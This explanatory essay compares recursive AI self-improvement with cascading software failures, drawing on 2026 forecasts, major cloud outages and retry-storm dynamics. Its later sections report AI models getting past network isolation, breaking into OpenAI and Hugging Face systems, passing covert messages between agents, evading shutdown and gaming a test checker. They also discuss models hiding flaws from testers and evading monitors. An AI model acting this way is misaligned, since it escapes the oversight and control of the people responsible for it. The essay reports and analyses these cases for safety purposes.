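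In a smaller pilot survey with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The experts thought it would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. That is close to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 60%, which is based on the same kind of assumption. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about when AI will be able to replace human researchers, though 18 people are too few to settle that.

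### Faster forecasts and the forecasters' record

Patel's forecast moved the other way in 2026. Early in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel estimated that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

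The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 another solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields of mathematics, but argues that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories care mostly about whether a new method works and little about theory.

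The comparison depends on how easily AI can check its own research, since testing a training method can require far more resources than verifying a proof. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a good measure of progress that AI can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel added that methods invented for one task have often worked on many others.

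Both points are persuasive, but the lucky reruns in Epoch AI's InnovationEval show that agents can game even a clear measure. Patel expects the loop to produce about six years' worth of progress in one year, as much as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the chance of that is between 18% and 57%.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast in the same month. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. This is roughly when a company would prefer its AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

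Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, from which they infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They were right to revise a model that had failed so badly, but they relied heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

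Paul Christiano's forecast is faster still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's account, in which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, if there is no slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Recent experience gives some reason to discount the slow forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached that score almost as soon as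 the survey closed.

Forecasts of rapid progress have also been wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. These results all concern how quickly AI gains abilities while people run the research, and nobody yet has a record of forecasting what happens once AI runs it.

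### The assumptions that divide the experts

CSET brought specialists together in July 2025 and found that they often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, each gain helps with the next, and progress explodes. A second begins the same way, but further improvements become too hard to find and progress fizzles out. In a third, which CSET names after Amdahl's law in computing, some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central even if progress is fast.

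Davidson and Houlden's simulation can produce the first two outcomes, depending on r and the ceiling, but not the other two, because it begins when AI has already taken over every research task. A sceptic who expects either of the latter has no reason to argue over the value of r, since they think the scenario r describes would never start.

Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Models have since scored above 70 on OSWorld, which supports the second explanation, but a sceptic can reply that AI has only mastered another task that is easy to define and check. Similarly, the growing share of code that AI writes may mean that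 AI is on its way to doing the whole job, or that it is getting through the easy part quickly and approaching the hard part. CSET observes that when no bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to tell whether none exists or one has yet to take effect.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar split in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted that it would bring explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

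The most common distinction was between having ideas and carrying them out. Fifteen researchers, both optimists and sceptics, made it, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can already produce plenty. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. If the student is right, AI could do most of the day-to-day work and still depend on people for the most important decisions.

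Where people work may affect what they believe as well as what they know. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. Some participants added that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Field and colleagues can't determine which effect is stronger from this sample, because they did not choose the participants at random and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part.

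Some evidence could still narrow the gap. CSET suggests watching whether researchers keep finding new tasks that only people can do, and how much compute companies give to experiments designed by AI. It also warns that the hardest research tasks may show little sign of automation until shortly before AI can do everything. In METR's pilot, forecasters said how their estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change, from 20% to 20.5%. A result on day-long tasks would have told them little, because many already expected AI to pass that test by 2027.

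## How ordinary software failures spread

A software fault can spread in several ways. A company may copy it to millions of machines, or a fault in one service may stop the services that depend on it. A fault may also start a feedback loop that prevents recovery even after engineers have removed the original cause. Such loops cause some of the worst outages, but unlike recursive self-improvement, they amplify a fault instead of an ability. Real outages often combine these patterns.

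Engineers call a failure cascading if it spreads from one component to others that depend on that component or must take over its load. The most famous outage of recent years mostly did not spread this way.

### One fault copied to many machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. Its product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques.

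CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The new file required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files and CrowdStrike's tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The program that checks new files was written to expect 21 values from Falcon, so it let the faulty file through.

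Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta alone cancelled about 5,000 flights in three days.

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file with a corrected version 78 minutes later, at 05:27 UTC rather than 04:09, according to the timestamps in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. Computers that came online after that were safe. But Falcon loads early in the start-up process, so many of the affected machines crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the correction. According to Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage*, someone had to start each machine in a recovery mode, find the faulty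 file and delete it. Many machines were still out of action four days later. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

In the CrowdStrike outage, no crashed computer caused another to crash. The number of crashes was roughly proportional to the number of machines that received the faulty file, and it stopped growing once CrowdStrike replaced the file.

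CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. An article in ;login:, a magazine for systems engineers, explains that a gradual release would have left some customers without protection against new attacks for longer. But faults this severe usually become obvious within minutes, so even a short delay between groups of customers would have prevented most of the damage. The article compares the outage with one at the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023, when an automatic update also reached many machines quickly and left them unable to recover by themselves.

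### A fault passed along dependencies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, storage and databases. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services use DynamoDB to keep track of their own work, so they began to fail too.

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory, which returns the numerical addresses of the servers to contact. AWS updates these records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the available servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

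1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB with its own old one.
4. The second Enactor was clearing away old plans at the time, and deleted the one that had just come into use.

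The deletion left DynamoDB's record with no addresses. Programmers call such an error a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a new plan and engineers had to repair the record manually.

New connections to DynamoDB began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Customers then had trouble signing in, running programs and starting new virtual servers. Some effects reached other regions. Customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not log in with certain credentials anywhere in the world, because Redshift was checking those credentials through a service in Northern Virginia. AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as it was designed to do in an emergency. But its designers had planned only for one of its subsystems not responding, and when that subsystem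 returned invalid account information, the site blocked legitimate users.

Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 AM, just over two and a half hours after the outage began. But AWS did not consider the event over until 2:20 PM, almost twelve hours later.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and checks the machine every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

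When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and it queued them again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The backlog kept itself going even though the original fault was gone. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other fixes, they limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were active again by 5:28 AM.

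The backlog then spread to the software that distributes network settings to new virtual servers. AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, were testing new servers before their settings arrived. The tests failed, so the load balancers removed working equipment from service, then restored it when a later test succeeded. This switching overloaded the testing system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed even more capacity. Engineers turned off the safeguard at 9:36 AM, and connections recovered. The software distributing network settings caught up at 10:36 AM.

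### Failures that outlast their cause

EC2's backlog was a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps a system degraded after the original cause has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced a general framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Engineers had called them retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion, among other names.

A metastable failure has a trigger and a sustaining effect. The trigger is a temporary event, such as a surge in traffic or a network fault, that overloads the system. The sustaining effect is a reaction to the overload that creates more work or reduces the system's capacity. If this effect is strong enough, the system stays overloaded after the trigger is gone.

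*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how a system becomes vulnerable. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the system can now serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that level of traffic, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. If the cache can refill only with answers from the database, it may stay nearly empty because the database is too overloaded to supply them. Companies knowingly run systems in this condition because it is much cheaper than keeping enough spare capacity to do without the cache.

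### A retry storm, step by step

The most common sustaining effect is the retry. Programs that get no response usually resend the request, which works well if a message was lost but makes an overload worse.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Each client waits one second for an answer before trying again, and makes up to four attempts. The server processes requests in order and can queue up to 5,000.

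The server now stops for four seconds. In the first second, 800 requests arrive. In the next, the clients repeat those 800 while 800 new ones arrive, making 1,600. The number rises to 2,400 in the third second and 3,200 in the fourth. The queue fills up just after the third second.

The server then returns to full speed, but each request that enters the queue waits about five seconds, and the client times out before the server answers. The server is handling 1,000 requests a second, but none of this work is useful. Every request fails, so clients make all four attempts, and the load stays at 3,200 a second even though people are sending no more new requests than before.

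Without retries, the same four-second stop would have left 3,200 requests waiting. The server can handle 200 more requests a second than it receives, so it would have cleared them in 16 seconds.

The operator can end the storm by temporarily turning away new requests. If fewer than 250 a second are admitted, even four attempts at each add up to fewer than 1,000 a second, and the queue begins to shrink. Once the wait falls below one second, requests succeed on the first attempt and the retries stop.

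| New requests a second | Attempts if all fail | Time until answers arrive within a second |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3,200 | Never |
| 400 | 1,600 | Never |
| 250 | 1,000 | Never |
| 240 | 960 | About 100 seconds |
| 100 | 400 | About 7 seconds |

Once the queue is empty, the operator can let all 800 requests back in and the server stays healthy. This shows that the system has two stable conditions at the same level of demand.

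The limit of 250 assumes the worst case, in which every attempt fails, so a smaller cut may be enough in practice. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5, with up to three retries for each. A 200-second surge to 20 requests a second left the server still stuck 600 seconds after traffic had returned to normal. Cutting new requests to 8 a second produced a quick recovery, although the worst-case calculation would have required fewer than 2.5. The likely reason is that requests were waiting only slightly longer than the clients' nine-second timeout, so a modest cut let many of them succeed.

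AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a retry storm in September 2015. DynamoDB's storage servers regularly request their data assignments from a central service, and stop accepting customers' requests if the reply takes too long. A popular new feature had made these replies larger. After a brief network fault at 2:19 AM, many servers requested their assignments at once, the replies took too long, and the servers retried. The extra load then delayed replies to servers that the network fault had not affected, and many of them stopped accepting customers' requests too.

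Within 18 minutes, about 55% of customers' requests to DynamoDB were failing. Engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 AM they paused requests to it, which let them add capacity. DynamoDB was working again for most customers by 7:10 AM.

### Limits on the load and the damage

The load and damage from a retry storm are both limited. In the worked example, 800 new requests arrive each second and each is attempted at most four times, so the server never receives more than 3,200 attempts a second. At worst, the server answers none of them and 800 requests fail each second. DynamoDB's error rate in 2015 levelled off at about 55%.

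If clients never gave up, the load would have no such ceiling. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulated this case in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), and the number of unanswered requests kept growing without limit. Even then, at most 800 requests would fail each second. The total damage depends on how long the failure lasts and how many other services need the server. It can be enormous for a hospital or an airline, but it does not make the server fail in new ways.

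### Other ways to sustain a failure

Servers that take over one another's work can produce a similar effect without retries. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 lost email and other services for about 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that a July update introduced a defect that could make Microsoft's network gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, and a problem with the Teams app had moved extra traffic onto it. Traffic during the busiest hours of the North American day then raised the load enough to trigger the defect.

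In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) describes this combination of conditions as normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. When the first servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others, which made those more likely to freeze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If total traffic stayed the same, the rest each faced about five times their usual load. Engineers restarted servers, but many froze again as soon as they received traffic.

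A system can also lose capacity to its own maintenance work. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter that caused problems through garbage collection, the process by which a program frees memory it no longer needs. As more jobs waited, garbage collection had more memory to search and took more processing time away from the jobs, so even more of them had to wait. Operators cut traffic twice, eventually to more than 20% below its level before the problems began, but the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

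Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is a symptom and that the underlying fault is a cycle of reactions, each sensible in isolation. A client retries to get its answer, a server works through its queue to clear it, and each keeps the other from returning to normal. In their view, a metastable failure need not involve overload. At a large gaming platform, for example, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Their theory explains more than one based on load alone, and it fits the behavior of the load balancers at AWS, which kept removing and restoring working servers.

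### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, although some of the reports lacked the detail to be sure. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or undetected bugs, and many failures had more than one trigger. The failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted just over three days.

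These figures suggest that metastable failures are a small share of all incidents but a much larger share of serious ones. They don't give a reliable rate, because companies choose which incidents to report publicly and often omit the details that would identify a feedback loop.

The same problem affects more recent outages. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine that made headlines within six days in November 2026, including the Microsoft outage. In another, about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds saturated a US air traffic network. The leading theory was that a newly installed router in Arkansas had triggered them. That could have been a retry storm, but too few details were published to tell. For several of the nine, Hochstein found no public explanation of what had failed. None of the nine appears to have been a cyberattack. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages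 Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) likewise attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

### Standard defences

Staged release limits how many machines a fault can reach. A company sends a change to a small group first, watches for problems, then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this for its detection files after the 2024 outage, and now also lets customers decide when to accept them. The method works best for faults that appear immediately. Microsoft had released its July update gradually over several weeks and seen no problems, because the defect appeared only under heavy load. Its load tests had also missed the defect, because they used older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible to it.

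**Rollback**, or returning to the last version that worked, is the obvious remedy for a bad update, but the affected machines must be able to receive the old version. The ;login: article recommends crash rejection, which the internet company Akamai developed about 20 years earlier after a similar problem. With crash rejection, a program that crashes on a new file automatically discards it and goes back to the previous one. Rollback is less useful against a metastable failure, since undoing the trigger leaves the sustaining effect in place.

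**Limits on retries** weaken that effect. In the worked example, the server can handle 200 attempts a second beyond the 800 new requests, so capping retries at 10% of new requests would keep the load to 880 and prevent the storm. Limits matter even more when requests pass through several services. If three services in a row each make four attempts, one request can become 64 by the time it reaches the last server. Clients can also wait longer after each failure, which is called exponential backoff. This ended the storm in a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, but it also makes people wait longer for answers. The team prefers to have the server handle first attempts before retries. In the worked example, the server would then answer all 800 new requests immediately and use its remaining capacity for retries.

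**Load shedding** means refusing some requests so that the others succeed. Operators used this or similar direct methods in more than 55% of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. A short queue sheds load automatically, because the server refuses new requests once the queue is full. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5, from clients that waited five seconds for an answer. After a ten-minute surge, the server stayed stuck if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if it could hold 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, and by then the clients have given up. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request the server accepts is answered in time. After the 2025 outage, AWS planned to limit incoming work to some of EC2's systems according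 to how much was already waiting.

**Isolation** divides a system into parts that can fail separately. After the 2015 outage, AWS planned to split DynamoDB's central service into many copies, each responsible for only some of the storage servers. During the 2025 outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But divisions can fail under stress. Microsoft had separated its gateway servers into regional units, but another fault let the 2026 failure spread between them. Isolation also helps little if every part runs the same defective software, so the ;login: article suggests that neighbouring hospitals might use different systems, despite the extra cost.

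Safeguards can make failures worse, as retries, automatic failover and traffic redistribution each did in one of these outages. AWS therefore plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It is also building tests of EC2's recovery process, because EC2's worst problems began only after DynamoDB had recovered.

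## How self-improvement differs from a cascading failure

Recursive self-improvement and the worst cascading failures both involve positive feedback, in which one change causes more change in the same direction. Both also have a threshold, at which each round produces as much change as the one before. If each round produces 0.9 times as much, the total never exceeds ten times the first change, however long the process runs. If each round produces 1.1 times as much, the change fifty rounds later is about 117 times the first. The same arithmetic applies to extra load on a server and, in Burtsev's model, to gains in AI research.

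Operators can be slow to respond to both cascading failures and self-improvement. In 2025, AWS engineers took hours to deal with the after-effects of the DynamoDB fault. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the company's network filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The incident was misbehaviour on a training task rather than a runaway self-improvement loop, but a laboratory would rely on the same kinds of alarm and shutdown to control such a loop.

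After the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of OpenAI, asked "what on earth makes you think we are ready for AGI?" if a single bug could take down airlines, banks and shops. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level abilities.) He also said that a similar problem with AI would have ten times the impact, as reported in Business Insider's *The Microsoft-CrowdStrike outage could spur a Big Tech trust reckoning* (2024).

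Marcus has a good point about preparedness. Airlines and hospitals had let an outside company change the core of their computers without a trial run, and many had no other way to work when the computers crashed. Organisations that come to rely on AI agents could be just as exposed. But no feedback loop drove the outage, so it is not evidence about takeoff. The tenfold figure appears to be a guess, since the article gives no calculation for it.

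### Six points of comparison

Writers on takeoff and engineers who study outages seldom discuss each other's subjects, so the comparison below is mostly an inference from what each group has found separately.

| | Cascading failure | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What the loop increases | Load and errors | Capability |
| What bounds it | Total loss of service | A ceiling that nobody has located |
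| Are changes selected for success? | No | Yes |
| Length of a cycle | Usually seconds or minutes | Minutes for small edits, months for a new model |
| Do repairers keep their advantage? | Usually | Unknown |
| Past experience | Decades of outages | Partial loops only |

The most basic difference is that a cascading failure stops a system from doing its job, while self-improvement makes the system better at it. In a retry storm, the servers run at full capacity but deliver nothing useful. Each round of self-improvement gives the laboratory an AI that does more of what the laboratory wanted. The danger is that the AI could change too quickly for anyone to test it properly, even if its aims are harmless, or that it may have the wrong aims, which could be dangerous even if it improved slowly.

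During an outage, customers complain and revenue falls, so everyone involved wants it to end. A self-improvement loop produces better test scores and products, so the people watching it have reasons to keep it going. The usual alarms are also less useful, because engineers set them to go off when errors rise or responses slow down, and a successful loop would tend to reduce errors and speed up responses.

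A cascade also has an obvious worst case. At most, a service fails all of its requests, and engineers can work out in advance which other services depend on it. The worst case may still be terrible, for instance if the service stores a hospital's patient records, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for self-improvement. Davidson and Houlden's guess at the limit for software improvements alone spans ten orders of magnitude.

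It is hard to tell from early growth where the limit lies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the beginning of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens out, can look just like an exponential, because whatever will eventually limit growth starts out very small. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling is used up. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, then after a tenfold gain the growth rate is still 99% of what it would be with no ceiling. With a ceiling of a million times the starting level, it is 99.999%. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to tell these apart. The unknown ceiling could also turn out to be low, in which case the self-improvement loop would stop early and do less harm than a serious AWS outage.

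### Selection, speed and repair

In a self-improvement loop, a person or program tries many changes and keeps the ones that work, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its agents. If one approach stops producing gains, the search moves on to others, so the process can get past an obstacle. In a retry storm, by contrast, clients resend the same requests in the same way, and nothing tests different retry patterns and keeps those that overload the server most. A cascade that reaches a well-isolated service stops there.

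Selection can also favour gaming the test, as it did with the agent that removed the checker's markers. Ordinary software faults can escape testing, as CrowdStrike's did, but no search selected them for doing so.

Cascades are faster than self-improvement, at least for now. One cycle of the retry storm in the earlier example takes a second, while a laboratory needs months to train a leading model. Those months give people time to test each model before it helps build the next. Small self-improvement loops, such as an agent editing its own harness, already run much faster than model training, but their gains have levelled off.

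The generation time of self-improvement could get shorter, whereas the interval between retries in a cascading failure stays fixed or, with exponential backoff, gets longer. A week-long safety review fits easily into a three-month generation. If a generation took three days, the laboratory would finish two more before the review of the first was complete. The review would have to get faster, or the laboratory would have to wait for it.

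Engineers dealing with an outage usually have the advantage. The fault doesn't change in response to what they do, so they can study it, try several remedies and eventually restart the system. They can lose that advantage for a while, as they did in 2015, when a central AWS service was too overloaded to accept the commands that would have given it more capacity. Even then, the engineers were dealing with a fault that had no understanding of the system.

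The outcome of self-improvement depends on whether the tools for checking AI improve as fast as the AI does. Each new generation could help people find flaws in the next one. The closest evidence is from computer security, where AI helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders a possibly temporary advantage. If something similar is true of self-improvement, people have a better chance of building good checks now than later. This is an inference from computer security, and it may not carry over, because a model and the people checking it need not be opponents the way attackers and defenders are.

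Engineers also have far more experience with outages than with recursive self-improvement. They have hundreds of public incident reports, and they can cause failures on purpose to see what happens, as Netflix does to its own systems with a tool called Chaos Monkey. Nobody has seen a fully automated self-improvement loop. The experiments on self-rewriting programs covered only part of the loop, and nobody could safely start a full one as a drill.

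Experience with one AI model may also be a poor guide to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers work towards writing safety cases before they continue large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already require them. Aircraft engineers can rely on the same physics from one design to the next, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

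### A worm that copied itself

The Morris worm of 1988 sustained its own spread but didn't improve. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November. The worm copied itself between Unix computers by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing passwords. On each machine, it checked whether a copy was already running. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result to keep the worm out, so one time in seven the new copy stayed anyway.

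One in seven was much too often, and infected machines accumulated copies until they were too slow to use. A widely quoted estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

By the comparison above, the worm was closer to a cascade than to self-improvement. The loop increased the number of copies and the load on each machine, but every copy had the same abilities as the first, and nothing selected better ones. The supply of vulnerable computers limited its spread. Thirteen doublings are enough to get from one machine to more than 6,000, and three more would have covered the whole internet of the time. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within a couple of days, although some sites had disconnected from the network and learned of the fixes late.

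It differed from a modern outage in that almost nobody had dealt with anything like it. The US government funded the first national team for such emergencies soon afterwards. So a lack of experience with a process doesn't by itself make it resemble self-improvement.

A worm could share some features of self-improvement. If its copies varied and the ones that spread best left the most descendants, the worm would undergo selection. If an AI model directed it and found new flaws as administrators fixed the old ones, the administrators would lose some of their advantage. Even then, the worm would not be improving itself recursively unless it also produced better models to direct later copies.

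### A flaw that models pass on

AI labs already use models to write training data, fix training code and grade other models' work, so a flaw in one model could end up in the next. In rare cases, today's models show misaligned behaviour, meaning they act against what their developers intended. Anthropic considers it possible that this behaviour will compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Ord adds that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every model that comes after it.

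This case has features of both processes. The flaw spreads along a dependency, from each model to the one built with its help, just as DynamoDB's fault spread to EC2. But the models keep working and may become more capable with every generation. The flaw may spread because the models perform well enough that developers give them more of the work.

Whether a flaw grows or shrinks across generations also depends on a threshold. Suppose a model misbehaves in one action out of 1,000, and each generation does so 1.5 times as often as the last. After ten generations, the rate is about 6%. If testing and correction remove half of the flaw each time, the rate instead falls by a quarter per generation, to about one action in 18,000 after ten generations. In this example, the flaw shrinks if testing and correction remove more than a third of it each generation.

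These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the flaw shows up in tests. Testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault at least once, and about 54,000 for a one-in-18,000 fault. Ord's scenario is harder to guard against than Anthropic's because a random fault would eventually appear with enough trials, while a model that deliberately hid its behaviour from testers might never reveal it.

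OpenAI did something like a rollback after the incident of 20 September. TechSpot reports that the model involved would not resume training and that OpenAI planned a fresh run with additional work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. A fresh start would remove a flaw that existed only in the old model's weights, but not one that the model had already passed on through data or code that the laboratory kept. To trace such a flaw, engineers would need to know what each model had contributed to its successors.

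### An outage that slows the loop

A cascading failure can also slow self-improvement. The crash of tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic is a small example. While the jobs were failing, they produced neither better models nor experimental results. The company does not say how much training time it lost.

In the earlier worked example of accelerating progress, a three-day halt to all research would delay everything after it by three days and leave the shape of the curve unchanged. The same halt would hold up more progress if it came later, because once doublings take only three days, a whole doubling would otherwise have happened in that time.

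A permanent loss of chips would matter much more. If a laboratory lost half its research chips on the first day, each doubling in that example would take about 1.5 times as long, though progress would still accelerate. An outage or a power shortage would turn acceleration into a slowdown only if the losses kept growing, or if research could not continue without the missing chips. Anthropic lists a sudden fall in the supply of compute or electricity among the events that could dramatically slow AI progress.

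Claude's quick repair of the crash also shows how AI can weaken this brake. Faster repairs shorten the delay each breakdown adds to the loop, and if training systems break down often, those repairs are a real contribution to the next model.

A laboratory that used AI to do more research could also help cause the outages that interrupt its work. According to Anthropic, AI-written code is straining the infrastructure that all programmers share. GitHub, the site where developers build most of the world's software, recorded about one billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Heavier load makes an overload failure more likely if capacity doesn't keep up.

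### Which defences carry over

Staged release should carry over fairly well, but the early stages matter more for self-improvement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, says that the company moves a model from isolated research to staff use and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. Staff use gives the model access to the internet, internal messages, source code and OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company regards as a big change in risk. It also lets the model help build its successor, so a laboratory that checked carefully only before public release could already be several steps into the self-improvement loop.

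Isolation is less dependable against self-improving AI than against ordinary faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet during a test of their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the models reached the internet through an internal server that stored software packages, and wrote files to that server to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate.

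The server became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began its security response the next day. An unstable server looks like an ordinary outage to an engineer, so companies that run powerful agents may need to ask both which component broke and whether an agent caused the failure.

OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it says that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore combines both with monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous actions. If one layer fails, another may limit the damage or alert someone. Aviation and cloud computing rely on the same principle, but it works best when the layers fail for unrelated reasons, and a model clever enough to get past the isolation may also be good at evading the monitor.

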